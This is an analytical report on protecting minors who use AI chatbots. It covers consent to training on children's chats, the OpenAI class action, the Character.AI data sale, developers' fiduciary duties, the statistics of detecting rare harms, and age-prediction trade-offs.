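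Under section 1568.5 of California's Civil Code, a minor's statement that a parent has consented does not count as consent. Under section 6701 of the state's Family Code, a minor cannot delegate a power or make a contract about personal property not in her immediate possession or control. The plaintiffs argue that the terms violate section 6701 and are therefore void, as if they had never existed. If so, there is no arbitration clause to enforce, and no child needs to cancel anything or stop using ChatGPT. They add that the age a child typed is irrelevant, so the class would include minors who claimed to be adults.

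The plaintiffs want the court to declare the terms void and OpenAI's way of obtaining parental consent ineffective. They also want a share of OpenAI's equity, or its value in cash, in proportion to the data each child contributed. The complaint compares OpenAI to someone who makes wine from stolen grapes and must then pay for the wine. It would be difficult to work out how much of OpenAI's value came from the children's data. The complaint values OpenAI at over $1 trillion. If a court attributed a hypothetical 0.01% of that to minors' chats, the award would be about $100 million, or $10 each for 10 million minors.

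The plaintiffs' challenge to parental consent looks stronger than their challenge to the contract. OpenAI's terms require a parent's permission, but the plaintiffs allege the company never contacts parents to get it. Their lawyer, Paul Yetter, said OpenAI treats a child's click on "Continue" as proof that the parent agreed. The challenge to the contract, under section 6701, requires a court to accept that chats are the kind of property the law covers. The plaintiffs call this straightforward, but the court in *C.M.D. v. Facebook* rejected a similar argument about names and pictures. That decision was unpublished, so it does not bind later courts.

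OpenAI had not filed an answer when Bot Mutiny reported the case a day later. A spokesperson's comments that week appear to concern lawsuits by eight states, which mainly accuse the company of misleading parents about safety. The company disagreed with the states' allegations and pointed to the protections in its teen mode. Those suits overlap with the class action because the states also accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users are children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

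### Privacy law for children under 13

The 12-year-old is young enough to be covered by the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the US federal law on children's data, but her mother cannot sue under it. Only government agencies, chiefly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states, can enforce it. This probably helps explain why the class action relies on contract law.

COPPA requires a company to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects personal data from a child under 13. A child's claim that a parent agreed is not enough. The parent can give consent by, for example, signing a form, making a card payment or showing identification. Parents can later refuse further collection and have the data deleted, and a company may not require a child to provide more data than an activity reasonably needs.

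These duties apply to a company in two situations:

- Its service is directed to children. Regulators look at the subject matter, characters, language, advertising and actual audience, among other things. A talking toy would qualify, and a chatbot that helps adults write code would not.
- It has actual knowledge that a particular user is under 13. A company that merely ought to have guessed does not have actual knowledge.

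A general-purpose chatbot with a minimum age of 13 normally falls outside the "directed to children" test. If a 10-year-old enters a false birthday, the company can say it didn't know the user was a child. This gives companies a reason not to check users' ages too closely. It is harder to decide what a company knows when it runs a chatbot than it was with earlier websites, because a child may tell the chatbot that she is in fifth grade, and the company's software may estimate her age from what she writes. It is not obvious when such information counts as the company's knowledge if no employee has read it.

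In 2025 the FTC revised the COPPA rule, giving companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The revised rule prohibits keeping children's data indefinitely and adds biometric identifiers, such as voiceprints, to the list of personal data. It also requires companies to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explained that disclosure for training AI is not integral. The new consent requirement covers data that leaves the company, so a developer that trains its own model on children's chats may be able to rely on a parent's general consent if its notice described the training.

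### The gap from 13 to 17

COPPA's protection ends when a child turns 13, and no equivalent federal law requires parental consent for 13- to 17-year-olds. A chatbot company in the United States can therefore train on a 15-year-old's chats under terms that she may be too young to be held to.

Some states fill part of the gap. California requires opt-in consent before a business sells the personal data of someone it knows is under 16, but a developer that uses the data to train its own model isn't selling it. Since June 2025, New York has gone further by requiring a service that knows a user is aged 13 to 17 to get the user's informed consent for any processing that isn't strictly necessary for a permitted purpose. The service must also make refusal the most prominent option. This is much closer to real consent than clicking a "Continue" button, but it still depends on the company knowing the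 user's age.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a higher default age. Under Article 8, children can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, though countries can lower this to as young as 13. Below the age that applies in their country, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that this has happened. Consent must also be specific and freely given, which makes it hard for a company to require consent to training on a child's data as a condition of using the chatbot.

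But Article 8 applies only when a company relies on consent. The GDPR also lets companies use data for their "legitimate interests" if the person's own interests don't outweigh them, and it requires particular care when that person is a child. A developer that trains its models on this basis doesn't have to ask a 15-year-old or her parents first. She can object afterwards, much as an American teenager can opt out.

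### The sale of Character.AI

Consent given to one company may also end up benefiting another. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for sale. The data on offer included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Each chat was linked to the user's profile and internet address, and sometimes to a risk score the company had assigned. Some users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. In a test by two consumer groups, one such character said that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me".

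On 14 November Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract the two companies signed two days later. The price was $10 million plus some liabilities. The deal depended on a court order that allowed the chats to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and cleared the buyer of liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI's promises to the buyer about user consent, age checks and minors lapsed at closing, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy after the sale.

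US bankruptcy law lets a judge authorise such a transfer even if the company promised customers that it would not sell their personal data. An independent privacy ombudsman must first have a chance to advise the court, and the judge cannot approve the sale if someone shows that it would break other laws. The official who oversees bankruptcy cases appointed an ombudsman on 18 November.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia then objected. They argued that Character.AI had told users it would not sell their data and that state law prohibited the sale, particularly of chats written by minors. The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the chats. The states asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations, as Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats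 from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Character.AI had also tried to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. The judge approved the opening bid only on condition that it name the backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company stated on 2 December that users' information would move with the platform so that they could keep their characters and chat histories, but that it would not transfer under-18 users' accounts or the associated data. Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

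The exclusion benefits minors, and their chats seem not to have been essential to the sale, since the final bid was more than three times the opening one. But it probably misses many children's conversations. It does not cover minors who gave an adult's birthday, unless the company has identified them some other way. On a plain reading, it also does not cover someone who joined at 15 in 2023 and is now 18, although the states had asked for protection of chats created when users were minors. The company did not announce what it would do with the data it withheld.

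The buyer is also getting Character.AI's models. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) notes that the company trains on users' interactions, according to its own documentation. The states had asked the court to exclude the sensitive data and any models trained on it. The announcement lists the AI models among the assets sold, with no exception for those trained on children's interactions.

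### Withdrawing a chat from a model

A company can easily stop using a chat in future training and, with more effort, delete the stored copies. Removing the chat's influence from a finished model is much harder. Training slightly adjusts billions of numbers in response to enormous amounts of text, and no particular group of them holds one girl's account of her parents' divorce. But models can still memorise passages and reproduce them word for word. King told Congress that researchers had shown this with text from the internet, and warned that chats are far more revealing. Filters that block outputs such as phone numbers don't remove what the model has learned, and they can fail on complicated prompts.

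The reliable way to remove a chat from a model is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for each person who withdraws consent. Researchers are working on cheaper "unlearning" methods, but some of these have turned out to hide information instead of removing it. A practical compromise is to leave withdrawn chats out of the next model's training data. This requires records of where the data came from, which some companies have. Jones reports from the states' filings that Character.AI assured its bidder it could largely trace its training data and the consents behind it. Even then, withdrawn chats can still influence the new model, because developers often build it from the old one or train it on the old one's answers.

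Regulators can also order companies to destroy models built with data they should never have used. In 2022, the FTC obtained an order requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models and algorithms built with data from children under 13. The FTC imposed a similar requirement on the photo app Everalbum over biometric data. European data protection authorities also list deleting a model as a possible remedy. Destroying a model that hundreds of millions of people use would be out of proportion to one user's withdrawal of consent, but the threat gives companies a strong reason to obtain valid consent before training.

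Withdrawal has limits elsewhere too. When someone leaves a medical trial, researchers may often keep the results they already have. Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, but this doesn't make the earlier use of their data unlawful. An honest consent screen could therefore say that switching training off will protect new chats but that the company can't fully undo training on earlier ones. Because a child can't fully reverse the choice to allow training, it calls for more care, which is an argument against turning training on by default.

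### Permission, opt-in or a ban

A developer could follow the research model and require a parent's permission and the minor's assent before training on the minor's chats or including the minor in a test. This would respect both of them and make the company explain what it plans to do. But parents would often approve a risk they know little about, and a company that got millions of routine approvals might think it had done its duty.

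An opt-in rule would keep training off until someone turns it on. King recommends this for users in general, and as of 2025 Google already asked teenagers to opt in. It is clearly better than an opt-out because it protects minors who ignore the setting. But a company can design the request badly, such as by having a friendly character ask a 13-year-old to help it learn.

In early 2026, the US privacy group EPIC, with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, released a model bill that would prohibit companies from training chatbots on minors' inputs, whether or not they or their parents consent. The bill would also require adults' affirmative consent. More than 70 organisations have endorsed it, and legislators have introduced it in several states. A ban makes sense when neither the child nor the parent can judge the risk. But it works only if the company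 knows which users are minors, and a ban on training alone would not stop a company from testing a new persona on teenagers.

One objection to requiring a parent's approval is that it shuts out teenagers who need privacy from their parents. A boy who thinks he may be gay, or a girl whose father hits her, may not be able to ask for permission. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla et al., 2026) cites evidence that parental consent requirements in research tend to exclude the young people at highest risk, and that children may withhold sensitive information without assurance of confidentiality. This evidence concerns taking part in studies, but the same teenagers would plausibly avoid a chatbot that required a parent's approval. For a similar reason, many US states let minors consent alone to some kinds of care, such as treatment for sexually transmitted infections.

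The objection is much stronger against requiring parental consent for using a chatbot than against requiring it for training. The girl with a violent father may need someone to talk to, but that doesn't require a company to train on what she says. If training is off for all minors, she can use the chatbot without asking anyone for permission to share her data.

Excluding minors' data could also make chatbots worse for minors. Teenagers describe distress in their own slang, and a model trained on little of it may miss a warning sign. Cha and colleagues report that some safety tests rely on invented messages that sound like adults' prompts rather than young people's speech. Developers also need examples from minors to build software that estimates age. A broadly worded ban on using minors' data could obstruct both kinds of work.

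But a company does not need every child's chats for this. It could recruit a few thousand teenagers, pay them, get their assent and their parents' permission, and have an ethics board review the work. The company would also need other sources, because such a panel would under-represent teenagers with the most to hide. Cha and colleagues interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, and asked them to judge chatbots' replies to realistic problems. A developer can learn from such practitioners what a good reply looks like, which it often cannot learn from a teenager's thumbs-up.

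The best policy is probably to ban routine training on minors' chats, with a narrow exception for reviewed safety research that families have chosen to join. Tests of a chatbot's emotional style should require the same review and consent. Parents would still have to trust the company with everything it does without asking them, including the ordinary version of the chatbot their child talks to.

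## What does a developer owe minors when the harm is unknown?

A developer that doesn't know whether its chatbot harms children can't promise that it won't, but it can look for harm, keep a mistake from reaching many children at once, and undo a change that goes badly. These precautions cost money and slow the company down. The publisher of a sad novel doesn't owe them to a 14-year-old reader, so anyone who thinks a chatbot developer does needs to explain why the two cases differ.

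### Grounds for a duty

The usual argument that developers owe minors a duty of care combines four facts. Developers control the product, including how warm it sounds, what it remembers and when it refuses. They profit from its use, or hope to, and it seems unfair for them to profit from a risk while other people's children bear the harm. They can see patterns that no user can. A teenager knows only her own chats, but the company could check whether thousands of teenagers who chat past midnight gradually stop mentioning their friends. Developers also invite reliance by building a chatbot that remembers a teenager's troubles and asks how things went.

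Any one of these facts alone would support only a weak duty, but chatbot developers are unusual in that all four are true of them. A knife maker controls the design of its knives and profits from them, but doesn't see how customers use them. A phone company carries intimate conversations, but doesn't write any part of them.

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) argues on similar grounds that many developers are fiduciaries of their users. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or doctor, holds power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange bases his argument on three features of the relationship. The developer has continuing discretion over things central to the user's welfare, such as her mental health and her time. She can't protect herself against how the developer uses that discretion, and she comes to rely on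 the developer as she shares more and returns more often. In Lange's account, profit matters mainly because it tempts developers to misuse their position.

According to Lange, a fiduciary is someone who undertakes to act in another person's interest, where that person reasonably relies on the undertaking. Discretion over someone's welfare isn't enough, since employers have it too. Developers give this undertaking by designing a chatbot to seem attentive, constant and concerned for the user, and it counts even if the terms of use deny it. The undertaking is stronger when the chatbot is built for support or advice, draws out personal information, and is meant to be used over months. A developer is probably a fiduciary for a 14-year-old who brings her homework and her quarrels to the same account for a year, but it isn't one for a child who asks a single question about photosynthesis.

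A developer could object that a friendly tone is only a style, like a waiter's, and not a promise. That seems right about a single pleasant exchange, but it is less convincing when the chatbot brings up last week's quarrel unprompted and says it will always be there. A developer that dislikes the burden can also reduce it by building a chatbot that doesn't behave like a friend.

Once a developer is a fiduciary, Lange holds that it owes four duties. How much each one demands depends on the product.

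- Loyalty: the developer must not put its own interests ahead of the user's. If it tunes replies to bring people back, and coming back isn't always good for them, it has a conflict of interest.
- Care: it must make competent, informed decisions, and find out what it needs to know to make them.
- Candour: it must tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, both at the start and whenever the product materially changes. A companion that promises constancy also misleads its user if the company could withdraw it next month.
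- Good faith: it may revise the chatbot only for purposes that fit the relationship users entered. A company that makes its assistant more argumentative, because it thinks people ought to be challenged, can breach this duty even if it announces the change and loses money by it.

The overnight change to the girl's chatbot fails on candour because nobody told her about it. It may also fail on loyalty, depending on why the developer counted other users' good response in its favour. Lange does not object to signals that track real benefit. He treats satisfaction scores as an imperfect guide that becomes a loyalty problem if a company knows the scores are misleading but keeps using them because a correction would reduce use. Retention targets directly create a conflict between the company's interests and the user's. A fiduciary must eliminate such a conflict if it can, and otherwise neutralise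 it, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the chatbot behaves. If neither is possible, it must stop the conflicted activity.

### The duty to look for harm

The duty of care applies most directly to unknown harm. According to Lange, a developer breaches this duty if it could detect a pattern of accumulating harm but doesn't, even if it could not have prevented the harm. By this standard, OpenAI probably fell short in early 2025, when it had the means to search conversations for psychological distress but used them to search for fraud instead.

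A company can wrong people it hasn't hurt. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong, and so has a trustee who never opens the accounts of a fund that happens to grow. If a developer's duty began only once someone had proved harm, the companies that looked for it least would benefit most. Claimants could also use a company's findings against it in court, which gives it another reason not to look.

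No company can look for every possible harm. Lange limits the duty to reasonable inquiry, but doesn't let the developer alone decide what is reasonable. If a developer says monitoring would cost too much, reviewers with no commercial tie to it should be able to check its systems and cost models and publish what they find. It is currently hard even to find out whom to ask. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) examined the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found that none named the staff, managers or directors accountable for responsible AI.

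A developer might also design its system so that it can't see harm, and say that this protects privacy. According to Lange, the design legitimately limits the duty to look if the developer chose it for privacy, but breaches that duty if the developer chose it to avoid knowing. Motives are hard to prove, so a more practical test might be whether the developer also gave up other uses of the data. A developer that can't read children's chats to find distress, but can still train on them, is not mainly protecting their privacy.

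### Can a company be loyal to its users?

The idea of treating technology companies as fiduciaries is older than modern chatbots. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), the American constitutional scholar Jack Balkin started from lawyers, doctors and accountants, who may not use what clients tell them against those clients. He argued that online services hold similar information, but without a fiduciary duty they owe users only what their own terms promise. He wanted a basis for privacy law that would survive the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. A doctor generally has no right to repeat your secret, even where a stranger might. Balkin developed the argument in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015).

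Balkin's later restatement, in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), named duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. He added that these duties must "run with the data", so anyone who receives the data must accept them too. Under that rule, Character.AI could not have offered users' chats to a buyer that made no commitments about privacy.

The best-known criticism is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by the law professors Khan and Pozen. Their short introduction to that article, *Symposium*, uses Facebook as its example. Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Its paying customers are advertisers, so it has little economic reason to put users first. It also lacks a doctor's expertise, and it collects far more data than it needs to connect people with their friends. Most users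 don't understand the arrangement well enough to have agreed to it. Khan and Pozen also fear that calling Facebook a loyal caretaker would distract legislators from its business model and market power.

Law professor Andrew Tuch answers the point about shareholders in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020). Under Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, directors must pursue profit within the law, and they risk personal liability if they knowingly make the company break its obligations. If the law gave users a right to loyalty, directors would have to respect it, just as they must respect safety rules that reduce profits. Tuch adds that financial firms already have comparable duties to clients.

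This reply is good, but it works only once the duty is law. If the duty is only moral, a board that gives up growth to protect lonely teenagers does so by choice, and shareholders who disagree can try to replace the directors.

Lange responds with a narrower claim than Balkin's. His account covers only AI assistants that people use over an extended period, not digital platforms in general. It concerns how developers organise themselves rather than what users can sue for, and he presents it as an addition to regulation and competition policy. This narrower claim avoids some of the criticism, because a chatbot gives individual advice, unlike a social network, and needs at least some of what users tell it in order to answer.

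A fiduciary duty doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Lange concedes that engagement measures and training targets are so entangled in commercial assistants that they are hard to separate with current methods, and that a company unable to neutralise the conflict must stop. This is close to Khan and Pozen's point that loyalty to users would require a different business. They and Lange disagree about whether this counts against the duty. If a product for children can earn money only by working against them, the fault seems to be in the product. But calling the duty "fiduciary" is unlikely to change how such a company behaves unless a law enforces it.

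### When the user is a child

The grounds for the duty are stronger when the user is a child, because she is less able to protect herself and more likely to believe a chatbot that tells her it cares. Lange writes about users in general and leaves open cases of dependency and others where people don't choose the product freely. One such case is a pupil whose teacher assigns work on a chatbot. A developer that sells to schools can hardly owe her less because she had no choice.

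An adult client can often release a fiduciary from a conflict of interest by agreeing to it with full knowledge, as when someone lets a lawyer act for both sides of a house sale. A young child can't give that release, and a parent who knows little about the conflict is poorly placed to give it for her. Huang and colleagues, who built the EUDAIMONIA test of chatbots' social behaviour, make a similar distinction in their design code. Under the code, chatbots should not claim feelings or foster attachment by default, and only an informed adult may override these defaults, for instance by asking for role-play.

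The developer's loyalty should be to the child even if a parent pays for the account, just as a paediatrician's loyalty is to the patient. The developer should tell the parent in general terms what the chatbot does and when it changes, and give the child the same information in words she can follow. The child also has some claim to keep the content of her chats private from her parents.

Good faith needs the most adjustment for minors. Lange is suspicious of developers who remake a product to suit their own view of what is good for people, and he would want a special justification even for protecting vulnerable users, unless the law requires it. That suits a 16-year-old better than a 10-year-old, since adults routinely make such decisions for young children. But protective changes can also hurt users. Lange cites research on the companion chatbot Replika, where the share of posts about mental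 health in a user community rose roughly fivefold after an undisclosed update altered the companions' behaviour. A developer that decides its companion is bad for teenagers should therefore usually warn them, give them time and point them to other support before changing it.

### How many users a developer must watch

A duty to look is worth little unless the developer looks hard enough to find something, and rare harms require enormous numbers of users. Suppose a new version causes a serious crisis in 1 of every 10,000 minors who use it. If *n* minors use it and the company notices every case, the chance of seeing at least one is

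1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*.

This reaches 95% when *n* is about 30,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, applies a shortcut called the "rule of three" in reverse. If nobody among *n* people suffers the harm, the researchers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below 3/*n*. The table shows what this means for a developer that widens a release in stages.

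| Minors using the new version | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case | What seeing no cases would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% | Rates above 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | Rates above 1 in 3,333 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% | Rates above 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 30 | Nearly 100% | Rates above 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | Nearly 100% | Rates above 1 in 3.3 million |

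A company that tests on 1,000 teenagers and sees nothing wrong has learned almost nothing about whether a full release would harm 1,000 children. It would need to test on 30,000 users if it noticed every case of harm, and on 150,000 if it noticed only one in five, which is plausible when most children don't report bad experiences.

Seeing one case also doesn't show that the chatbot caused it, because some teenagers have crises anyway. To show cause, the developer has to compare groups, as in the earlier example of a version that raises serious distress among minors from 1% to 1.1% a month. With the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number needed in each group is roughly

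7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.011 × 0.989) / 0.001² ≈ 163,000.

The sample size calculation squares the difference of 0.001, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of users needed. Detecting a doubling of a rare harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes even more users than detecting this small rise in a common one, about 235,000 per group. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, note that random errors in classifying harms usually make a real difference look smaller, which makes it harder to detect.

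The developer can study fewer minors if it knows who is at risk. Suppose 1 in 10,000 minors suffers a crisis, and all the crises occur among the 1% who are already severely isolated. The rate in that group is then 1 in 100, so following 300 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Such a study would need close supervision, and it would miss any at-risk group that nobody had thought of, but it could reveal more than a test on 10,000 ordinary users.

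So even careful small tests will miss many serious harms. Unless the developer widens access in stages and checks closely for harm at each one, it will find the harm only after everyone has the product. Early users are still at risk in a staged release. In a stage with 30,000 minors, about three would suffer the crisis before the company had good reason to stop. That is far better than the 1,000 who would suffer it if everyone got the product at once, but it is still a strong reason to ask those families for consent first and watch their children closely.

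### How medicine handles the same problem

Companies that test medicines for children face the same problem. They usually begin with small groups of adults, move on to larger trials that compare the drug with a placebo, and only then include adolescents and younger children. For long-term drugs for non-life-threatening conditions, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long followed an international guideline that also applies to adults. That guideline, *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), puts the expected total at about 1,500 people, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and at least 100 for a year. It states that trials of this size will not characterise harms rarer than about 1 in 1,000.

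Regulators approve drugs knowing that they may have missed a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 patients, and they keep monitoring for harms afterwards. An FDA guideline calls for more data when the benefit is small, or when a drug may add to a problem that is already common among the people who take it. A chatbot that comforts teenagers would meet the second condition, because many of them are already distressed and the chatbot could make that worse.

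Trials often also have stopping rules, which define in advance what would halt them, so that nobody can explain away a harm after it happens. In *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938*, a small trial of a probiotic in healthy adults, experts first estimated how often fever, sepsis and other problems would occur by chance. They then set limits, such as 29 fevers or 3 cases of sepsis among 30 people over 56 days, that would stop the trial for review by a safety board.

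The history of antidepressants for young people shows how small trials can miss a harm. In the early 2000s, the FDA pooled 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in 4% of those on the drugs and 2% of those on placebo. Detecting a difference of that size reliably takes about 1,100 people per group, but the trials averaged fewer than 200 patients each, so hardly any of them could have found it alone. Nobody in the trials died by suicide, but by the rule of three, zero deaths among that many patients excludes only rates above about 1 in 1,500.

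*Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) describes how the suicide risk came to light. Companies had left many of the trials unpublished, and researchers had recorded suicidal events inconsistently. Experts at Columbia University re-reviewed the reports using a single set of definitions, without knowing who had taken the drug. In one company's own trials, a similar review found suicide-related events in 3.4% of patients on paroxetine and 0.9% on placebo, while the suicide questions on a standard depression scale showed no difference. A chatbot developer that relies on satisfaction ratings could miss a harm in the same way.

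### What suits a product that changes every month

Some safeguards from drug testing transfer easily to chatbots. A developer can start with adults and move to older teenagers before younger ones, and it can appoint outside monitors who see results as they come in and can publish them. Stopping rules suit chatbots even better than drugs, because a developer can restore the old version within a day. Surveillance after release should also be easier, since the company already receives the conversations, whereas a drug regulator relies heavily on reports from doctors and patients.

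Trials designed for a finished product are poorly suited to chatbots, which keep changing. At the pace of OpenAI's GPT-4o updates, a six-month study would cover two or three versions. Spielmans and colleagues describe a drug trial in which similar confusion about what participants were taking hid a result. Suicidal events had occurred in 10 of 109 adolescents on fluoxetine and 3 of 112 on placebo. A later paper by the trial's researchers reported 12 events in the placebo group because it included nine people who had since started taking an antidepressant. A chatbot study could likewise attribute harm to the wrong version if it didn't record which one each teenager was using when the harm occurred.

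The best solution is probably to study features instead of model versions. Memory, a warm persona and follow-up questions outlast any particular model. A developer could ask volunteers to use a chatbot with or without one of these features for six months, while updating the underlying model for both groups. It could also check each monthly update more briefly for sudden changes. This would cost less than a full trial of every update. It could still miss a harm that arises only when a particular model and feature combine, so the developer would have to keep monitoring for harm after release.

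Companies could also pool their results, as the FDA did with the antidepressant trials, if they agreed on what counts as a crisis or as dependence. But none of them has much reason to go first, because the first company to count these cases carefully may look like the most dangerous. In medicine, a doctor who knows the child decides whether she should have the drug, and chatbots have no such safeguard.

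### The costs of precaution

Delaying a new version can harm children too. If the version would cut serious distress from 1% to 0.9% of 10 million minors a month, each month of testing means 10,000 cases of serious distress that the company could have avoided. A rule that treats every change as suspect does not account for this harm, which is as real as the harm the rule prevents.

The best evidence again comes from antidepressants. The FDA's warnings about young patients, which began in 2003, aimed to make doctors monitor them more closely. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024) reviewed the 11 most rigorous of 34 studies. The only one that measured monitoring found no evidence that it increased. Several found that young people received less mental health care, and drug poisonings and suicide deaths then rose markedly. Spielmans and colleagues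 had earlier argued that there was only weak evidence that the warning caused harm, because such studies can't rule out other reasons for a rise in suicides, and poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts.

The fall in care is probably better established than its link to the deaths, and the dispute continues. In October 2026, Dawson and Pies concluded in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that the drugs don't increase completed suicides among younger patients. The same month, the British medicines regulator announced new safety information for patients after a major review (MHRA, 2026).

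A developer can reply that its caution, like a legislator's, should depend on what children stand to lose. It can fix dangerous replies about self-harm the same day and still spend a few months testing a warmer persona in stages. The objection remains strong for changes that plausibly help some minors and hurt others, and for restrictions that stop teenagers with nobody else to talk to from confiding in a chatbot. The antidepressant warnings also suggest that urging caution can reduce the help people get without increasing supervision as intended.

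### Monitoring and privacy

To notice that a teenager is slowly withdrawing from her friends, a company has to connect what she writes over many weeks. Lange acknowledges that a duty to know also gives the developer more power over users. The intrusion may be serious for minors, many of whom confide in a chatbot because they think nobody is watching.

Software can do most of the reading, but it makes mistakes, so people still have to check its results. Suppose a detector checks 1 million minors for a harm that affects 100 of them. It catches 90 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 children. Staff who read every flagged conversation would look into the private lives of more than 100 unaffected children for each affected child they found.

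The company doesn't always need to do that. To estimate how common the harm is, it could have reviewers read a random 1,000 of the flagged conversations with names removed. They would find about nine real cases, enough for a rough estimate. It could survey teenage volunteers about their sleep and friendships. It could also keep safety data away from its advertising and training staff and delete it quickly. These measures address much of the objection to counting cases.

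To help a particular child, someone has to look at her conversation and perhaps tell an adult, who may be the person she was writing about. A company that does this only when it sees signs of immediate danger will miss slower harms, but a lower threshold will expose the conversations of more children who were only having a bad week. No arrangement removes this conflict, which is the strongest objection to a duty to look for harm.

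### Parents, small firms and open models

Parents and developers are each responsible for what they can know and control. Parents can notice things that chat logs don't contain, such as a light on at 2 a.m. or a friend who has stopped visiting, and they can take a phone away. But they can't see whether the model has changed or whether thousands of other children have reacted badly to it, so a parent's negligence doesn't excuse a developer that failed to look for harm. Developers sometimes point out that children have parents, which is a weak objection to the duties described here but a stronger one to making companies supervise a child's daily routine, such as bedtime.

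Small firms have a better complaint, because they may have too few users to detect rare harms. If a start-up monitors all 5,000 of its young users and sees no crises, it has ruled out only rates above about 1 in 1,700. But Balkin argued that the duty depends on the trust and dependence a service creates, not on its size, and a child who confides in a small company's chatbot is no less exposed. The firm could use a model and persona that a larger company has already tested, or share data with others. If it can do neither, it could leave out the features most likely to create attachment. That might prevent some good products from reaching children, and it would favour the large companies that Khan and Pozen already consider too powerful.

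Open models, which anyone can download, are harder still. Lange assigns duties to whoever exercises the relevant control, so a company that runs a companion app on somebody else's open model must monitor it. He doesn't extend the account to people who run a model on their own computers, where no company sees the chats or can withdraw a bad version. The original developer could still test for harmful social behaviour before publishing the model, while it still has control. The lack of progress among the open models that Huang and colleagues tested suggests that this hasn't been a priority. Most teenagers use chatbots that a company hosts, so the gap is probably small for now. It would grow if strict rules for hosted chatbots led the most attached teenagers to run companions on their own computers.

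## How well do the current protections for minors work?

Most protections for minors start only once the developer has identified the user as a minor. A 14-year-old who gives an adult's birthday can therefore be left with only the general safeguards that adults also get, such as refusals of dangerous requests. Developers have added many protections since 2025, and outside researchers have started to test them. The protections work best against explicit dangers, such as requests for sexual role-play, and worst when a teenager mentions distress only in passing.

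### How developers work out who is a minor

The simplest form of age assurance is to ask users their age. This costs almost nothing and reveals little about them, but it identifies only the minors who tell the truth.

Developers use age prediction to identify minors. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor, based on the age of the account, when and how the person uses it, and the age the person stated. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation as a signal. If the model flags an account, the account stays active but moves into ChatGPT's teen mode. An adult can restore the adult version by proving their age.

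Any system for detecting minors will miss some of them and wrongly flag some adults. Suppose, using invented rates, that 5% of 1,000,000 accounts registered to adults really belong to minors. If the model catches 80% of the 50,000 minors and wrongly flags 5% of the 950,000 adults, it finds 40,000 minors, misses 10,000 and flags 47,500 adults. More than half of the flagged accounts belong to adults, because adults outnumber minors by 19 to 1.

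The company can trade one mistake for the other by changing how confident the model must be before it flags an account.

| Confidence required | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (catches 50% of minors, flags 1% of adults) | 25,000 | 25,000 | 9,500 |
| Medium (catches 80%, flags 5%) | 40,000 | 10,000 | 47,500 |
| Low (catches 95%, flags 20%) | 47,500 | 2,500 | 190,000 |

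Moving from medium to low finds another 7,500 minors and flags another 142,500 adults, or 19 adults for each minor. That may be acceptable if flagged adults lose only violent role-play. It is much harder to justify if the company demands an identity document from everyone it flags. So a company should apply mild protections even when it is unsure whether a user is a minor, and reserve document checks and account closures for cases where it is confident. OpenAI's arrangement roughly fits this, since flagged users can keep using ChatGPT in teen mode without proving their age.

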